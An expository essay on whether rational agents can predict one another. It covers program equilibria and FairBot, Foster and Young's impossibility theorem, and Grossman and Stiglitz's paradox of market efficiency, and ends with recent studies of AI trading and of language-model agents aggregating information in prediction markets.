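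With more than two players, the method may never finish running. If each program simulates each of two others with probability 0.95, it starts 1.9 simulations on average, each of those starts another 1.9, and the tenth generation contains about 600. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program draws its depth from the sequence, then simulates the others with the beginning of the sequence removed, so that they draw smaller depths. A program that draws zero acts without simulating any others. The shared sequence lets the programs sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff to which the others could limit that player. Without it, the programs cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

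Oesterheld's device does not help Moriarty. Suppose both players of matching pennies use it. Each shows heads with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulates the other. The first player then matches the simulated coin, while the second shows the opposite side. The simulations end after 20 levels on average, as before. The first player shows heads about 53 percent of the time and the second about 50 percent, independently of each other, so the coins match almost exactly half the time. They are independent because each player simulates a fresh run of the other's program, with different random numbers from the real run. In the prisoner's dilemma this difference did not matter, because every run ended in cooperation.

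### Predicting by proof

A program can also predict another without running it, by proving something about its code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire announced work on such programs that he and five colleagues had done in 2013. Their best-known program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other instead of waiting for each other as the simulating programs do, even though each needs a proof about a program that needs a proof about it.

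The reason is a theorem of logic that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system can prove the statement "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", then by Löb's theorem it can also prove *S* itself. Let *S* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *S* is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate, which makes *S* true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if *S* is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it can then prove *S*, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

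The two programs need not have identical source code, because only what can be proved about them matters. One of several variants, in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria (2022)*, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate. A practical version must also limit the length of the proofs it searches, and the limit must be high enough to include the proof it needs.

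Löb's theorem helps here because the proof makes its own conclusion true, but in matching pennies a proof would make its conclusion false. If both programs could find a proof that the second player will show heads, the first would show heads, and the second could work this out and show tails. So if the proof system proves only truths, neither program finds a proof, and each does whatever it is written to do when its search fails. A program that could search far enough might check that its opponent's search fails, read in the code what the opponent does in that case, and win, but this again takes more computing power than the opponent has.

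Proof and simulation both require the other agent's code and some assurance that the agent will run that code. Smart contracts, programs that carry out agreements automatically, come close to meeting this requirement when their code is public. Cooper and colleagues suggest that language models could play such games too, with the prompts people write for them serving as the programs. Proof also requires the code to be intelligible. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do, whereas a simulator only has to run it. An agent that cannot run its opponent has to learn from the opponent's past play.

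## Why rational opponents may never learn to predict one another

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which players who start with largely mistaken ideas about one another eventually learn from past play to make accurate forecasts.

The players play the same game for infinitely many rounds. A strategy gives the probability of each action in the next round for every possible record of past rounds. Each player starts with a belief that assigns probabilities to the strategies her opponent may be following. After each round she updates this belief by Bayes's rule, giving more weight to strategies that made the opponent's action likely. She follows the strategy with the highest expected payoff given her current belief, counting later rounds somewhat less than earlier ones.

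A belief contains a grain of truth if it gives the opponent's actual strategy some positive probability, however small. When each player's belief does, their forecasts become accurate in the long run, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a player of matching pennies thinks there is a 1 percent chance that her opponent always shows heads and a 99 percent chance that he tosses a fair coin. If he does always show heads, seven heads in a row raise the 1 percent to about 56 percent, and ten raise it to about 91 percent. If she had started at zero, the probability would have stayed at zero however many heads she saw.

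An accurate forecast here gives the right probabilities, so the accurate forecast for a fair coin is 50 percent. The theorem also covers only what the players actually do. Two players who have settled into defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may each predict the other's next defection correctly but be wrong about how the other would respond to an offer of cooperation.

The condition can also hold in the prisoner's dilemma. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from Kalai and Lehrer. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until either player defects, and will then defect forever. The best plan is to cooperate until shortly before the other seems likely to stop, and then to defect. Both players believed from the start that the other would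 follow a plan of this kind, so each player's beliefs include the strategy the other is using.

Beliefs like this are much harder to find for most games. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies where a player who thinks an opponent might use any of them has a best plan that is also in the set. For a long time only small sets were known to work, but Wyeth and colleagues construct a large one using hypothetical devices called reflective oracles.

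### Optimal plans that the opponent has ruled out

The economist John Nachbar proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense, each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not play.

In the 1996 working version, Nachbar illustrates this with matching pennies. Each player believes that the other will follow one of three plans, always showing heads, always showing tails, or tossing a fair coin every round. If the opponent is following one of these plans, the player will find out which. But none of the three is her best plan. She does better to see what the opponent shows in the first round and then bet that he will keep showing it.

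Suppose both players reason this way and both happen to show heads in the first round. The first player, who wants the coins to match, stays with heads. The second wants them to differ and switches permanently to tails. From then on the second player predicts the first perfectly, and the first loses every round. She has seen heads followed by tails, which rules out two of her three hypotheses, so she is certain that her opponent is tossing a fair coin. Against a fair coin every choice is equally good, so she has no reason to stop showing heads. After a thousand tails in a row she still forecasts a 50 percent chance of heads.

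She would have noticed her mistake if she had considered that he might react to the first round. Adding such plans to both players' beliefs does not solve the problem, because a player who can recognise more plans needs a more flexible plan to use what she learns, and that plan is again outside the enlarged set.

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003) explains this using matching pennies. For any fixed plan the first player might follow, the second has a plan that shows the opposite side every round and always wins, which Nachbar calls an "evil twin". Suppose the players' beliefs treat both of them alike and do not exclude trivial variants of a plan, such as the same plan with heads and tails exchanged. If the second player thinks the first might follow some plan, the first must then think the second might follow its evil twin. If the first player could learn to predict the twin,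 she would eventually see that she was losing and change course, so her original plan would not be optimal. Since every plan the players consider possible has a twin, none of these plans would be optimal.

Each player could also treat every plan as possible. The plans they consider would then include the best one, but by Putnam's diagonal argument, no player could learn to predict every possible opponent.

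Nachbar concludes that the players must be naive about each other to some degree. In the simplest models, each believes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, when in fact both are adapting to each other's play. It is as though, he writes, "each player were certain that he were more sophisticated than his opponent". He allows that prediction could succeed if the players happened to hold compatible beliefs, but then much of their coordination would have happened before the first round, and learning from play would not explain it.

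Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar requires players to be able to predict too much. Suppose two friends want to meet and each day choose between two cafés. If one friend always goes to the first café, that friend's evil twin always goes to the second. The two never meet, so a friend who wanted to meet and had learned the other's habit would not behave like the twin. Norman argues that players need only be able to learn strategies that are optimal for the opponent, and he shows that this is possible in many coordination games. The objection seems right for the friends, but it does not help with matching pennies, where the evil twin's strategy is the best one for him.

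### The ice-cream game

Nachbar's theorem depends on the players' initial beliefs, but Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that for some games, no choice of initial beliefs or learning method avoids the problem.

They begin with a version of matching pennies played for snacks. A and B play once a day, and their tastes never change.

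| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A shows tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

A still wants the coins to match and B wants them to differ, but neither knows how much the other likes ice cream or minds paying for it. In ordinary matching pennies, the players know each other's payoffs, so they can work out that each shows heads half the time in equilibrium. Here, A's equilibrium probability of showing heads depends on B's tastes, which A does not know.

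Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, ending with heads. A predicts tails for day eleven and therefore shows tails. But if B also predicts well, she expects this and shows heads, so A's forecast is wrong. As in ordinary matching pennies, if both players' choices are certain, one of them will want to switch. So if both are predicting well, at least one must be randomising.

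A strictly rational player randomises only if both sides of the coin have exactly the same expected value for her. Suppose B forecasts that A will show heads with probability 0.127. If A does show heads, B gains by showing tails, because she drinks a coke instead of buying a cone. If A shows tails, she gains by showing heads, because she eats chips instead of buying a milk shake. Writing *u* for her utility, she is indifferent only if

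0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake).

This requires her gain in the first case to be exactly 873/127 (about 6.87) times her gain in the second. At 6.88 times, she strictly prefers tails, and at 6.86 times, she strictly prefers heads.

B can make only finitely many different forecasts on any given day. If her forecast could take any value, she might still hit the balance by chance. Each day has four possible outcomes, so on day eleven there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, possible records of play. B's learning rule turns each record into one forecast, and her own tastes cannot affect that forecast, because A has never seen them and they are unrelated to his. Her tastes therefore don't affect which forecasts are possible.

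If chance draws B's utilities from a continuous range before the first day, the probability that they balance at any of these forecasts is zero, just as a dart thrown at a line has zero probability of hitting any of a million points marked on it. This remains true over infinitely many days. Almost certainly, then, neither B nor A will ever be indifferent. They therefore never randomise, so at least one of them makes a bad forecast every day.

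Foster and Young credit the economist James Jordan with first using this kind of argument, in 1993. Jordan showed that players who care only about the current round cannot learn a mixed equilibrium, whatever they believe. He also showed that if players know the distribution from which chance draws payoffs and use it correctly, their forecasts come to match an equilibrium. This second result is consistent with the ice-cream example because such forecasts are correct only on average over all the opponents who might have produced the same record. If half of those opponents are now certain to show heads and the other half tails, a 50 percent forecast of heads is well calibrated, but it is off by 50 percentage points for whichever opponent the player is facing.

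### What Foster and Young proved

In their theorem, numbers replace the snacks. Each player's payoff for each outcome is the usual plus or minus 1, with a small random amount added. These amounts are drawn independently from a continuous range, once, before play begins. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs. They then repeat the game forever, and both see every past action.

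Let *p* be a player's forecast of the probability that the opponent will choose some action in the next round, and let *q* be the probability with which the opponent intends to choose it. The player learns to predict if the average of (*p* − *q*)² over the first *T* rounds goes to zero as *T* grows. This allows occasional bad forecasts, even infinitely many. For example, a player who is off by one half in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and exactly right in all other rounds, has learned to predict, because her average squared error is 0.0025 after 10,000 rounds, 0.00025 after a million, and keeps shrinking toward zero. A player who forecasts 50 percent every round against an opponent who never randomizes has not learned to predict, because her average stays at 0.25.

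If the range of the random amounts is small enough, then for almost all random draws of the payoffs, with probability one, some player never learns to predict and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem holds whatever the players believe and whatever rule they use to turn the record of play into forecasts. It also holds however far-sighted they are, provided they give later rounds at least slightly less weight than earlier ones.

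The proof is much harder when players are far-sighted. They might choose an action because of how the opponent will respond later, and might follow conditional plans that are predictable for a while without any randomising. Foster and Young therefore assume that both players learn to predict, and derive a contradiction in three steps.

If both players have learned to predict each other, there must come a time when both forecasts are very likely to be good for many rounds in a row. From then on neither player can expect to win much, because the game is nearly zero-sum and each could secure a payoff close to zero by tossing a fair coin every round.

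Both players must therefore randomise in each of those rounds. If one were almost sure to show heads, the other would foresee this and win the round, and could then toss a fair coin in every later round. A player who values each round at 90 percent of the one before counts a win in the current round as a tenth of the value of all present and future play. As long as the random amounts in the payoffs are small enough, this is more than she could expect if neither player can win much.

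Finally, a player willing to randomise throughout such a stretch must be indifferent between showing only heads and showing only tails during it, assuming she plays as well as she can afterwards. If the stretch is long enough, even a tiny increase in her payoffs from heads makes showing only heads strictly better. So at most one value of those payoffs can leave her indifferent, and the probability of drawing exactly that value at random is zero.

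*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) claims in its published abstract that someone makes a bad forecast in a positive fraction of rounds. The manuscript makes the stronger claim that this happens in almost every round. The weaker claim is enough for the theorem, because errors of a fixed size in a positive fraction of rounds keep the average squared error away from zero.

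Young (2007) argues in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that the difficulty arises because "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned". A player who acts on what she has learned reveals something about it to her opponent, who then behaves differently, even if nobody announces a forecast.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires each player to choose every action with some probability, as in matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors. Foster and Young extend it to some other games that contain such a game within them. They also derive a corollary that in any finite game, if normally distributed random amounts are added to the payoffs, there is a positive probability that some player never learns to predict. This is because normal errors can be of any size, so they may turn the game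 into something like matching pennies. But the probability that learning fails could be tiny for two friends who strongly want to meet.

The theorem also concerns only forecasts by the players themselves. An outside observer may still find their average behaviour regular. In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player uses the share of rounds in which the opponent has shown heads so far as the forecast for the next round, and chooses the best response. If two people play matching pennies this way, the share of heads approaches one half for both, as in the equilibrium. But each player's choice in a given round is typically not random, so the forecast of one half that both come to make is wrong in nearly every round. Someone who wants to predict a large population of people or AI agents may care more about such averages than about individual forecasts.

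An observer can see patterns that the players miss. Nachbar mentions games with more than two actions in which fictitious play never settles down and goes through cycles that are obvious to an outside analyst. The players do not notice the cycles because they are certain that their opponent's probabilities are fixed. In Foster and Young's example, the players never randomise because they are never indifferent. An observer who knew their payoffs and learning rules could go further and calculate every choice in advance, as long as the players did not find out.

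For the players, "any learning rule" covers only rules that always produce the same forecast from the same record. It doesn't cover the case where B adds a small random amount to each forecast and then responds optimally to the result. She still makes a definite choice every day, but the choice now depends on a random draw that A can't see. From his side she is randomising, and he could be right to forecast 50 percent. The theorem doesn't exclude this, but B would be acting on forecasts she has deliberately added noise to, which is odd for a perfectly rational player.

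### Players who are only approximately rational

A more natural reply is that real players do not optimise exactly. Suppose B is playing for about a dollar, would be indifferent between heads and tails if A showed heads with probability 50.03 percent, and forecasts 50 percent. If B is strictly rational, she shows heads for certain, although she expects to earn only about a tenth of a cent more than from tails. If she ignored that difference, she could toss a coin, and A would be right to forecast a 50 percent chance of heads. The impossibility thus depends on players who act on payoff differences far too small for any person to care about.

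A smoothed best response can model a less exacting player. It makes the probability of an action rise gradually as the action becomes more profitable, instead of jumping from zero to one. A player who expects a tenth of a cent more from heads than from tails might then show heads 50.1 percent of the time, and one who expects a whole dollar more might show heads almost always. Players no longer need exactly equal expected payoffs to randomise, so the argument about finitely many forecasts no longer applies.

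Nachbar's objection still applies to Bayesian players who optimise only approximately. His 2003 paper shows that the conflict remains even if players may randomise and need only choose nearly optimal plans, provided the plans stay nearly optimal after everything the player thinks might happen. In the example with three plans, the losing player could not consider a hypothesis she had originally excluded, and she would have had the same problem if she had been content to earn a cent less than the maximum.

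*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003) removed this restriction. Each player holds a single hypothesis about the opponent's strategy and plays a nearly best response to it. She frequently tests the hypothesis against the opponent's recent actions and, if it fails, adopts another. The player who had seen a thousand tails in a row would have dropped the fair-coin hypothesis long before. A Bayesian cannot switch to a hypothesis she had ruled out at the start, because Bayes's rule never raises a probability from zero.

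Foster and Young show that such players come close to equilibrium without knowing anything in advance about each other's strategies or payoffs. For a small number ε, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time (95 percent if ε is 0.05), their strategies form an equilibrium from which no player could gain more than ε by deviating. Players whose best action depends on what the others do also learn to predict the others to within ε.

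This result, from the same two people, is a good answer to the 2001 theorem. A player who accepts slightly less than the maximum payoff and is willing to replace a failed hypothesis can usually predict her opponent, so the theorem does not show that conflict alone makes prediction impossible. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and two players with many possible hypotheses may have to try a great number before they find a pair that fits. Whenever one player changes her hypothesis, she also changes her behaviour, which may cause the other's hypothesis to fail.

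Players can also reach equilibrium without predicting each other. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) describes a still simpler learning rule that works without a player observing the opponent's actions. Two players reaching equilibrium is therefore not evidence that either has a good model of the other.

### Which features AI agents would share

Each night, a bank's AI agent can guard one of two groups of accounts, and a fraudster's agent attacks one of them. The bank wants the two choices to match and the fraudster wants them to differ, so the game is close to matching pennies. The bank does not know exactly how much each group of accounts is worth to the fraudster, and the fraudster does not know exactly what a theft would cost the bank. If neither agent can see the other's code and both find out the next morning what happened, each has to learn from observed behaviour. These are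 Foster and Young's conditions, which do not require the players to be human. More computing power would not help either agent, because the theorem already assumes that the players optimise perfectly.

The conditions fail if the agents can read each other's code and instructions. Each can then find out what the other is trying to achieve, so payoffs are no longer private. The agents might also use simulation and proof, as described earlier, although these did not let Moriarty predict an equally capable Holmes.

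Two agents built on the same language model could also start with more accurate beliefs about each other than two unrelated agents would, since each might consider what it would do in the other's position. This would make a grain of truth more likely, but it would not remove the conflict between the bank and the fraudster.

The assumption of exact optimisation fits present AI agents poorly. Language models usually generate text by sampling from probabilities, so an agent built on one may randomise even when it has a slight reason to prefer one action. This makes it more like the players in the 2003 model than those in the 2001 model. But sampling does not ensure that the probabilities are right. An agent that guards the first group of accounts on 70 percent of nights, when the equilibrium rate is 50 percent, is still easy to exploit even though it randomises.

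The bank may also replace its agent after a few months, and the fraudster may change targets. Both theorems assume that objectives stay fixed forever, so neither establishes how well the agents will predict each other before the next replacement.

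## Why a market cannot reward forecasters and be fully efficient

Traders have a milder conflict than the bank and the fraudster, who each gain by contradicting the other. A trader who forecasts that a share is worth more than its price can profit only by buying it, and her buying pushes the price up. Other traders who see the price rise can infer that somebody has good news, so she reveals part of her forecast by acting on it.

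In 1970, the economist Eugene Fama put forward the efficient market hypothesis, that prices always fully reflect all available information. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (Barucca and Morone, 2025) describes three versions of it. In the weak version, nobody can make predictable profits from market data such as past prices. The semi-strong version extends this to all public information, and the strong version to private information too, so even a director who knows about an unannounced merger could not expect to profit from it.

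Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot be fully efficient if information costs anything. If prices revealed all information, traders could get it for free by looking at prices, so nobody would pay for it. But prices contain information only because traders who have it act on it. If nobody paid for information, prices would reveal nothing, and it would be worth paying for again.

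This resembles the chase between Holmes and Moriarty, in which each step of reasoning reverses the last, but a market usually has a stable point in between. Grossman and Stiglitz call it "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". At that point, prices reveal some of the information, and the rest is worth just enough to cover what traders pay for it.

### A market with costly information

Suppose traders buy and sell shares in a mine. Each share will pay *u* = *θ* + *ε*, where *θ* depends on how much ore is in the ground and *ε* on the future price of the metal. A trader can learn *θ* by paying *c* for a geological survey, but nobody can learn *ε*. The two parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ<sub>θ</sub>² and σ<sub>ε</sub>². Traders can also hold cash, which earns no interest.

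All traders dislike risk to the same degree, *a*. A trader with final wealth *W* has utility −*e*<sup>−*aW*</sup>, so she wants to hold

(expected payoff − price) / (*a* × variance of the payoff, given what she knows).

If she has bought the survey and the price is *P*, this equals (*θ* − *P*)/(*a*σ<sub>ε</sub>²). If she has not, she has to estimate the payoff from the price.

The number of shares for sale per trader, *x*, varies randomly with variance σ<sub>x</sub>². Some owners, for example, sell because they need money for a house, whatever they think of the mine. Economists often attribute such trading to "noise traders", whose existence *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes as a theoretical hypothesis. Because of this random supply, a high price may mean that the survey was good or that few owners needed to sell, and a trader without the survey cannot tell which.

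Let *L* be the share of traders who buy the survey. For demand to equal supply,

*L*(*θ* − *P*)/(*a*σ<sub>ε</sub>²) + (1 − *L*) × (demand of the other traders) = *x*.

The other traders' demand depends only on the price. Someone who sees the price can therefore work out *θ* − (*a*σ<sub>ε</sub>²/*L*)*x*, which is *θ* mixed with noise from the random supply. The more traders buy the survey, the smaller the noise. The price reveals a fraction *r* of the variance of *θ*, where

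*r* = 1/(1 + *m*) and *m* = (*a*σ<sub>ε</sub>²/*L*)² σ<sub>x</sub>²/σ<sub>θ</sub>².

It remains to find *L*. For a trader with the survey, the variance of the payoff is *V*<sub>I</sub> = σ<sub>ε</sub>². For a trader without it, the variance is *V*<sub>U</sub> = σ<sub>ε</sub>² + (1 − *r*)σ<sub>θ</sub>². A trader who expects a profit of *z* per share and buys the best number of shares multiplies her expected utility by *e*<sup>−*z*²/2*V*</sup>, where *V* is the variance she faces. Averaging this over all the results the survey might have shows that the survey multiplies expected utility by √(*V*<sub>I</sub>/*V*<sub>U</sub>), and paying for it multiplies expected utility by *e*<sup>*ac*</sup>. Utility is negative here, so a smaller multiple is better. Traders are indifferent between buying the survey and doing without it when

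*e*<sup>*ac*</sup> √(*V*<sub>I</sub>/*V*<sub>U</sub>) = 1.

Taking logarithms, the survey is worth (1/2*a*) ln(*V*<sub>U</sub>/*V*<sub>I</sub>) in money, and in equilibrium this equals its cost. Solving for what the price leaves hidden gives

1 − *r* = (*e*<sup>2*ac*</sup> − 1) σ<sub>ε</sub>²/σ<sub>θ</sub>².

For example, suppose *a* is 1, both parts of the payoff have variance 1, and supply has variance 0.01. The table shows how the value of the survey falls as more traders buy it.

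| Traders who buy the survey | Variance of *θ* that the price reveals | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.347 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.294 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.203 |
| About 19% | 78% | 0.100 |
| 40% | 94% | 0.029 |
| About 70% | 98% | 0.010 |
| All | 99% | 0.005 |

If the survey costs 0.1, about 19 percent of traders end up buying it. If only 10 percent bought it, it would be worth twice its cost, and more traders would want it. If 40 percent bought it, it would be worth less than a third of its cost, and some would stop. At a cost of 0.01, about 70 percent buy it, and the price reveals about 98 percent of what they learn. Nobody buys the survey if it costs more than 0.347, and everybody does if it costs less than 0.005.

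The price in this market falls short of full efficiency because research costs money, even though the traders understand one another perfectly. Unlike the players in Foster and Young's theorem, traders without the survey know exactly how prices and payoffs are related on average, as they might after watching the market for many years.

### Less noise, fewer forecasters

One might expect prices to reveal more if fewer people sold for reasons unrelated to the mine. But the supply variance does not appear in the last formula, so it has no effect on what the price reveals in equilibrium. It only affects how many traders buy the survey. With a cost of 0.1 and everything else as before:

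| Variance of supply | Traders who buy the survey | Variance of *θ* that the price reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.0025 | 9% | 78% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 78% |

Random selling hides what the informed traders are doing. When there is less of it, their purchases show up more clearly in the price, so the survey is worth less to any one trader. Some traders stop buying it, which makes the price less informative. This continues until the survey is worth 0.1 again, which happens when the price reveals 78 percent, as before.

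Without random selling, there is no equilibrium unless the survey costs at least 0.347, in which case nobody buys it. If even a few traders bought the survey at 0.1, the price would reveal *θ* exactly, and each buyer could save 0.1 by reading the price instead. If nobody bought it, the price would reveal nothing, and every trader would want the survey because it would be worth 0.347.

This reasoning assumes that each trader is too small to affect the price, and so expects the price to stay just as informative if she stops paying for information. The assumption is more plausible for a market with thousands of small investors than for one with three large funds.

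Grossman and Stiglitz point out that trading would stop before the noise reached zero. In their model, people trade because their beliefs differ, and nearly everyone believes the same thing when hardly anyone has the survey or when it is so cheap that everyone buys it. If running a market costs anything, the market may then close because there is too little trading.

Opening more markets can have a similar effect. Suppose an exchange offers a bet on whether the mine will pay more than expected, and no random selling affects its price. Traders could then combine the two prices to work out both the random supply and *θ*, and the paradox would return. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that competitive markets can reach equilibrium only because opening new markets is expensive, which limits their number.

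More accurate research always makes the price more informative, but it can raise or lower the share of traders who pay for it. Suppose the payoff's total variance stays at 2 and the survey still costs 0.1. If the survey explains a quarter of that variance, about 15 percent of traders buy it. If it explains half, as in the example above, 19 percent do. If it explains nine tenths, only about 9 percent do, because the price then reveals 98 percent of what they learn.

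### Efficiency as a matter of degree

Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they wanted to "redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it", and their proof rules out only perfect efficiency. When the survey cost 0.01, the information missing from the price was just 2 percent as large as the information in it, and a trader who treated that market as fully efficient would rarely regret it. How much the paradox matters in practice therefore depends on how expensive the relevant information is.

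A second reply is that profits from forecasting do not by themselves show that a market is inefficient. In equilibrium, traders who buy the survey earn more from trading than those who don't, but only by enough to cover its cost and the risk they take. Similarly, an investment fund that beats the market by 1 percent a year and spends that 1 percent on analysts only matches the market after costs.

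Both replies seem right, but trading profits still cannot pay for research if market prices reveal all of its results.

Experiments with human traders suggest that actual prices are often well under 98 percent informative. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. He also cites work by Bossaerts and colleagues on real prediction markets. Only the small minority of traders who were well informed earned the profits that informed traders should earn, and markets that included them forecast better.

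The equilibrium also describes a market that has had time to settle. Before then, a trader who discovers a new method may earn well above its cost until others copy her. Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger, quoted by Barucca and Morone, think returns in an efficient market can be predictable, but only "locally in time", because people who find a pattern trade on it until it disappears. Hedge funds that adopted generative AI may have been in this position. Sheng and colleagues, cited by Galanis, found that these funds earned 2 to 4 percent a year more in abnormal returns than other funds, although better-run funds may simply have adopted AI sooner.

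Barucca and Morone expect cheap AI forecasters to make markets more efficient by reducing the cost of finding a good trading strategy. They do not test this hypothesis. It is consistent with the example, where cutting the cost of the survey from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the share revealed from 78 to 98 percent. But a geological survey produces new facts, whereas an AI system often only analyses data that everyone already has.

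### AI traders and the value of an upgrade

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, models what happens when traders get better at analysing public data. Each investor has the same public record and a private clue, such as something she learned by visiting a supplier. Better AI helps her extract more from the public record, which leaves less for her to learn from the clue.

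Suppose *θ* still has a variance of 1 after an investor has analysed the public record. The error in her clue also has a variance of 1, as does the part of the payoff that nobody can know. Ignoring what she might learn from the price, she would buy a third of a share more for each one-unit increase in the clue. If stronger AI reduces the remaining variance of *θ* to 0.5, she buys only a quarter of a share more. Her forecasts improve, but less of her private information gets into the price.

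The price may still become more useful to people with weaker tools. When advanced traders act on patterns they have found in public data, an investor who could not have found them can learn something about those patterns from the price. Shimao proves that both effects can occur in the same market.

He also derives the value of extra computing power under ideal conditions. It is 1/*a* times the information about the payoff that an investor gains from it, beyond what she already knows from the price, her clue and simpler analysis. With normally distributed variables, that information is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances, so the formula is the same as for the value of the geological survey. Extra computing power is therefore worth less when the price already reflects similar analysis by competitors.

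The sizes of these effects come from simulated markets. Shimao solved one numerically under the model's ideal conditions. In that market, the spread of advanced AI reduced what prices revealed beyond advanced public analysis by about 13 percent and raised what a less capable observer could learn from prices by about 36 percent. The benefit of upgrading fell by more than half, from 0.0233 to 0.0102 in the model's units of money.

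In another set of simulations, neural networks learned from market data and then traded. Shimao took a group making up 55 percent of investors and compared markets where none of the group had stronger networks with markets where all of it did. When the whole group had them, seeing the price improved a limited observer's forecasts by 12.4 percent more than when none did, and an advanced observer's by 6.8 percent less. The benefit of upgrading, before subtracting the cost of the computers, fell from 0.0213 to 0.0119, or about 44 percent.

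These averages come from only three training runs. Shimao measured them after six rounds of retraining, and the networks kept changing when he continued with fresh data. The 44 percent therefore describes a market that is still adjusting and is not an estimate for any real exchange.

Retraining also made prices less informative about private clues. Investors who upgraded changed the prices that everyone else was learning from. Those who kept their old systems then retrained on the new prices, and they accounted for much of the additional loss of information. This makes the effects of AI trading harder to predict, since they depend partly on how people who have not adopted it respond.

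Shimao also looked for evidence outside the simulations, using 58,807 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 of how far American companies' quarterly earnings would differ from what analysts expected. He gave both a simple statistical model and a richer one the current share price, the company's market value and the latest monthly return. These market data reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60 percent and the richer model's by 0.14 percent.

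This supports the claim that prices are more useful to people who have analysed less. But both improvements are very small, and the second is not clearly different from zero. The data also do not identify which investors were using AI, so they cannot establish that AI trading changed what prices revealed.

In the last part of the study, Shimao tested two language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, on 50 company records with the names removed. Each prompt included a fictional research note predicting good or bad earnings, and he measured how far the forecast moved when he switched the note. When the models also had the company's past share returns, the newer model responded about 6 percent less to the note than the older one.

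The newer model's smaller response to the note may have little to do with anything it learned about the company. Extra public information should make a model respond less to the note, but both models responded more when they had the past returns, which are public. In an earlier test on 20 other records, Shimao secretly replaced the company-specific part of the returns with another company's, and most of the gap between the models remained.

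### Can AI agents combine what they know?

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders reason perfectly about what prices mean. Galanis tested whether AI agents can do this. He gave each of three agents a different piece of information about a company, such as whether sales in one country would exceed a million, and let them trade on whether the company's profits would exceed a million. Together, the three pieces always determined the answer. A "yes" share paid £1 if the answer was yes and nothing otherwise, so its price could serve as a probability.

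The agents took turns to trade with an automated market maker, which adjusts the price by a fixed formula. A trader who cares only about the current round does best to move the price to the probability she believes. The market maker loses money when the price moves towards the truth, about £69 in total if the price starts at £0.50 and ends at the correct answer. The traders' reward therefore comes from whoever runs the market and does not depend on noise traders. The agents also received their information for free, so the cost of research cannot explain any failure of such a market to combine what they know.

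In the easiest version, the share pays if at least two of three facts, A, B and C, are true, and each agent knows one of them. All three are true. The first agent knows A and sets the price at 0.75, since only one of the four possibilities for B and C would make the share worthless. The second agent infers from this price that A is true. He also knows B, so he sets the price at 1.

In the hardest version, the share pays only if exactly two of the facts A, B and C are true. The first agent knows B and C, the second knows A and C, and the third knows A and B. All three facts are again true, so the share is worthless.

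1. The first agent does not know whether A is true, so she sets the price at 0.5. The others can infer that B and C are not both false, because she would then have set it at 0.
2. If C were false, the second agent could now infer that B is true. Since he knows A, he would know the answer for certain and would move the price to 0 or 1. He leaves it at 0.5, so C must be true.
3. The third agent knows that A and B are true and has now learned that C is too, so he sets the price at 0.

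The third agent has to draw a conclusion from a price that did not move. This is a version of the logic puzzle in which people try to work out the colour of their own hats.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families. In April he ran 576 more with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table's last two columns give the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct price, with January's four most capable teams for comparison.

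| Version | The share pays if | Median probability of the correct answer, January | Within 0.1, January's best teams | Within 0.1, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are true | Almost 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | All three are true (one is false) | Almost 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are true (and they are) | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are true (all three are) | 0.50 | 22% | 17% |

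The April models did better in the first three versions but not in the fourth, where the small decline could easily be due to chance. The markets that failed in the fourth version now ended near 0.5 instead of being confidently wrong, which is an improvement for anyone who relies on the price. Newer models may do better still. The January models described the hat puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it in a separate session, but the reasons they gave for their trades suggest that none recognised it in the market.

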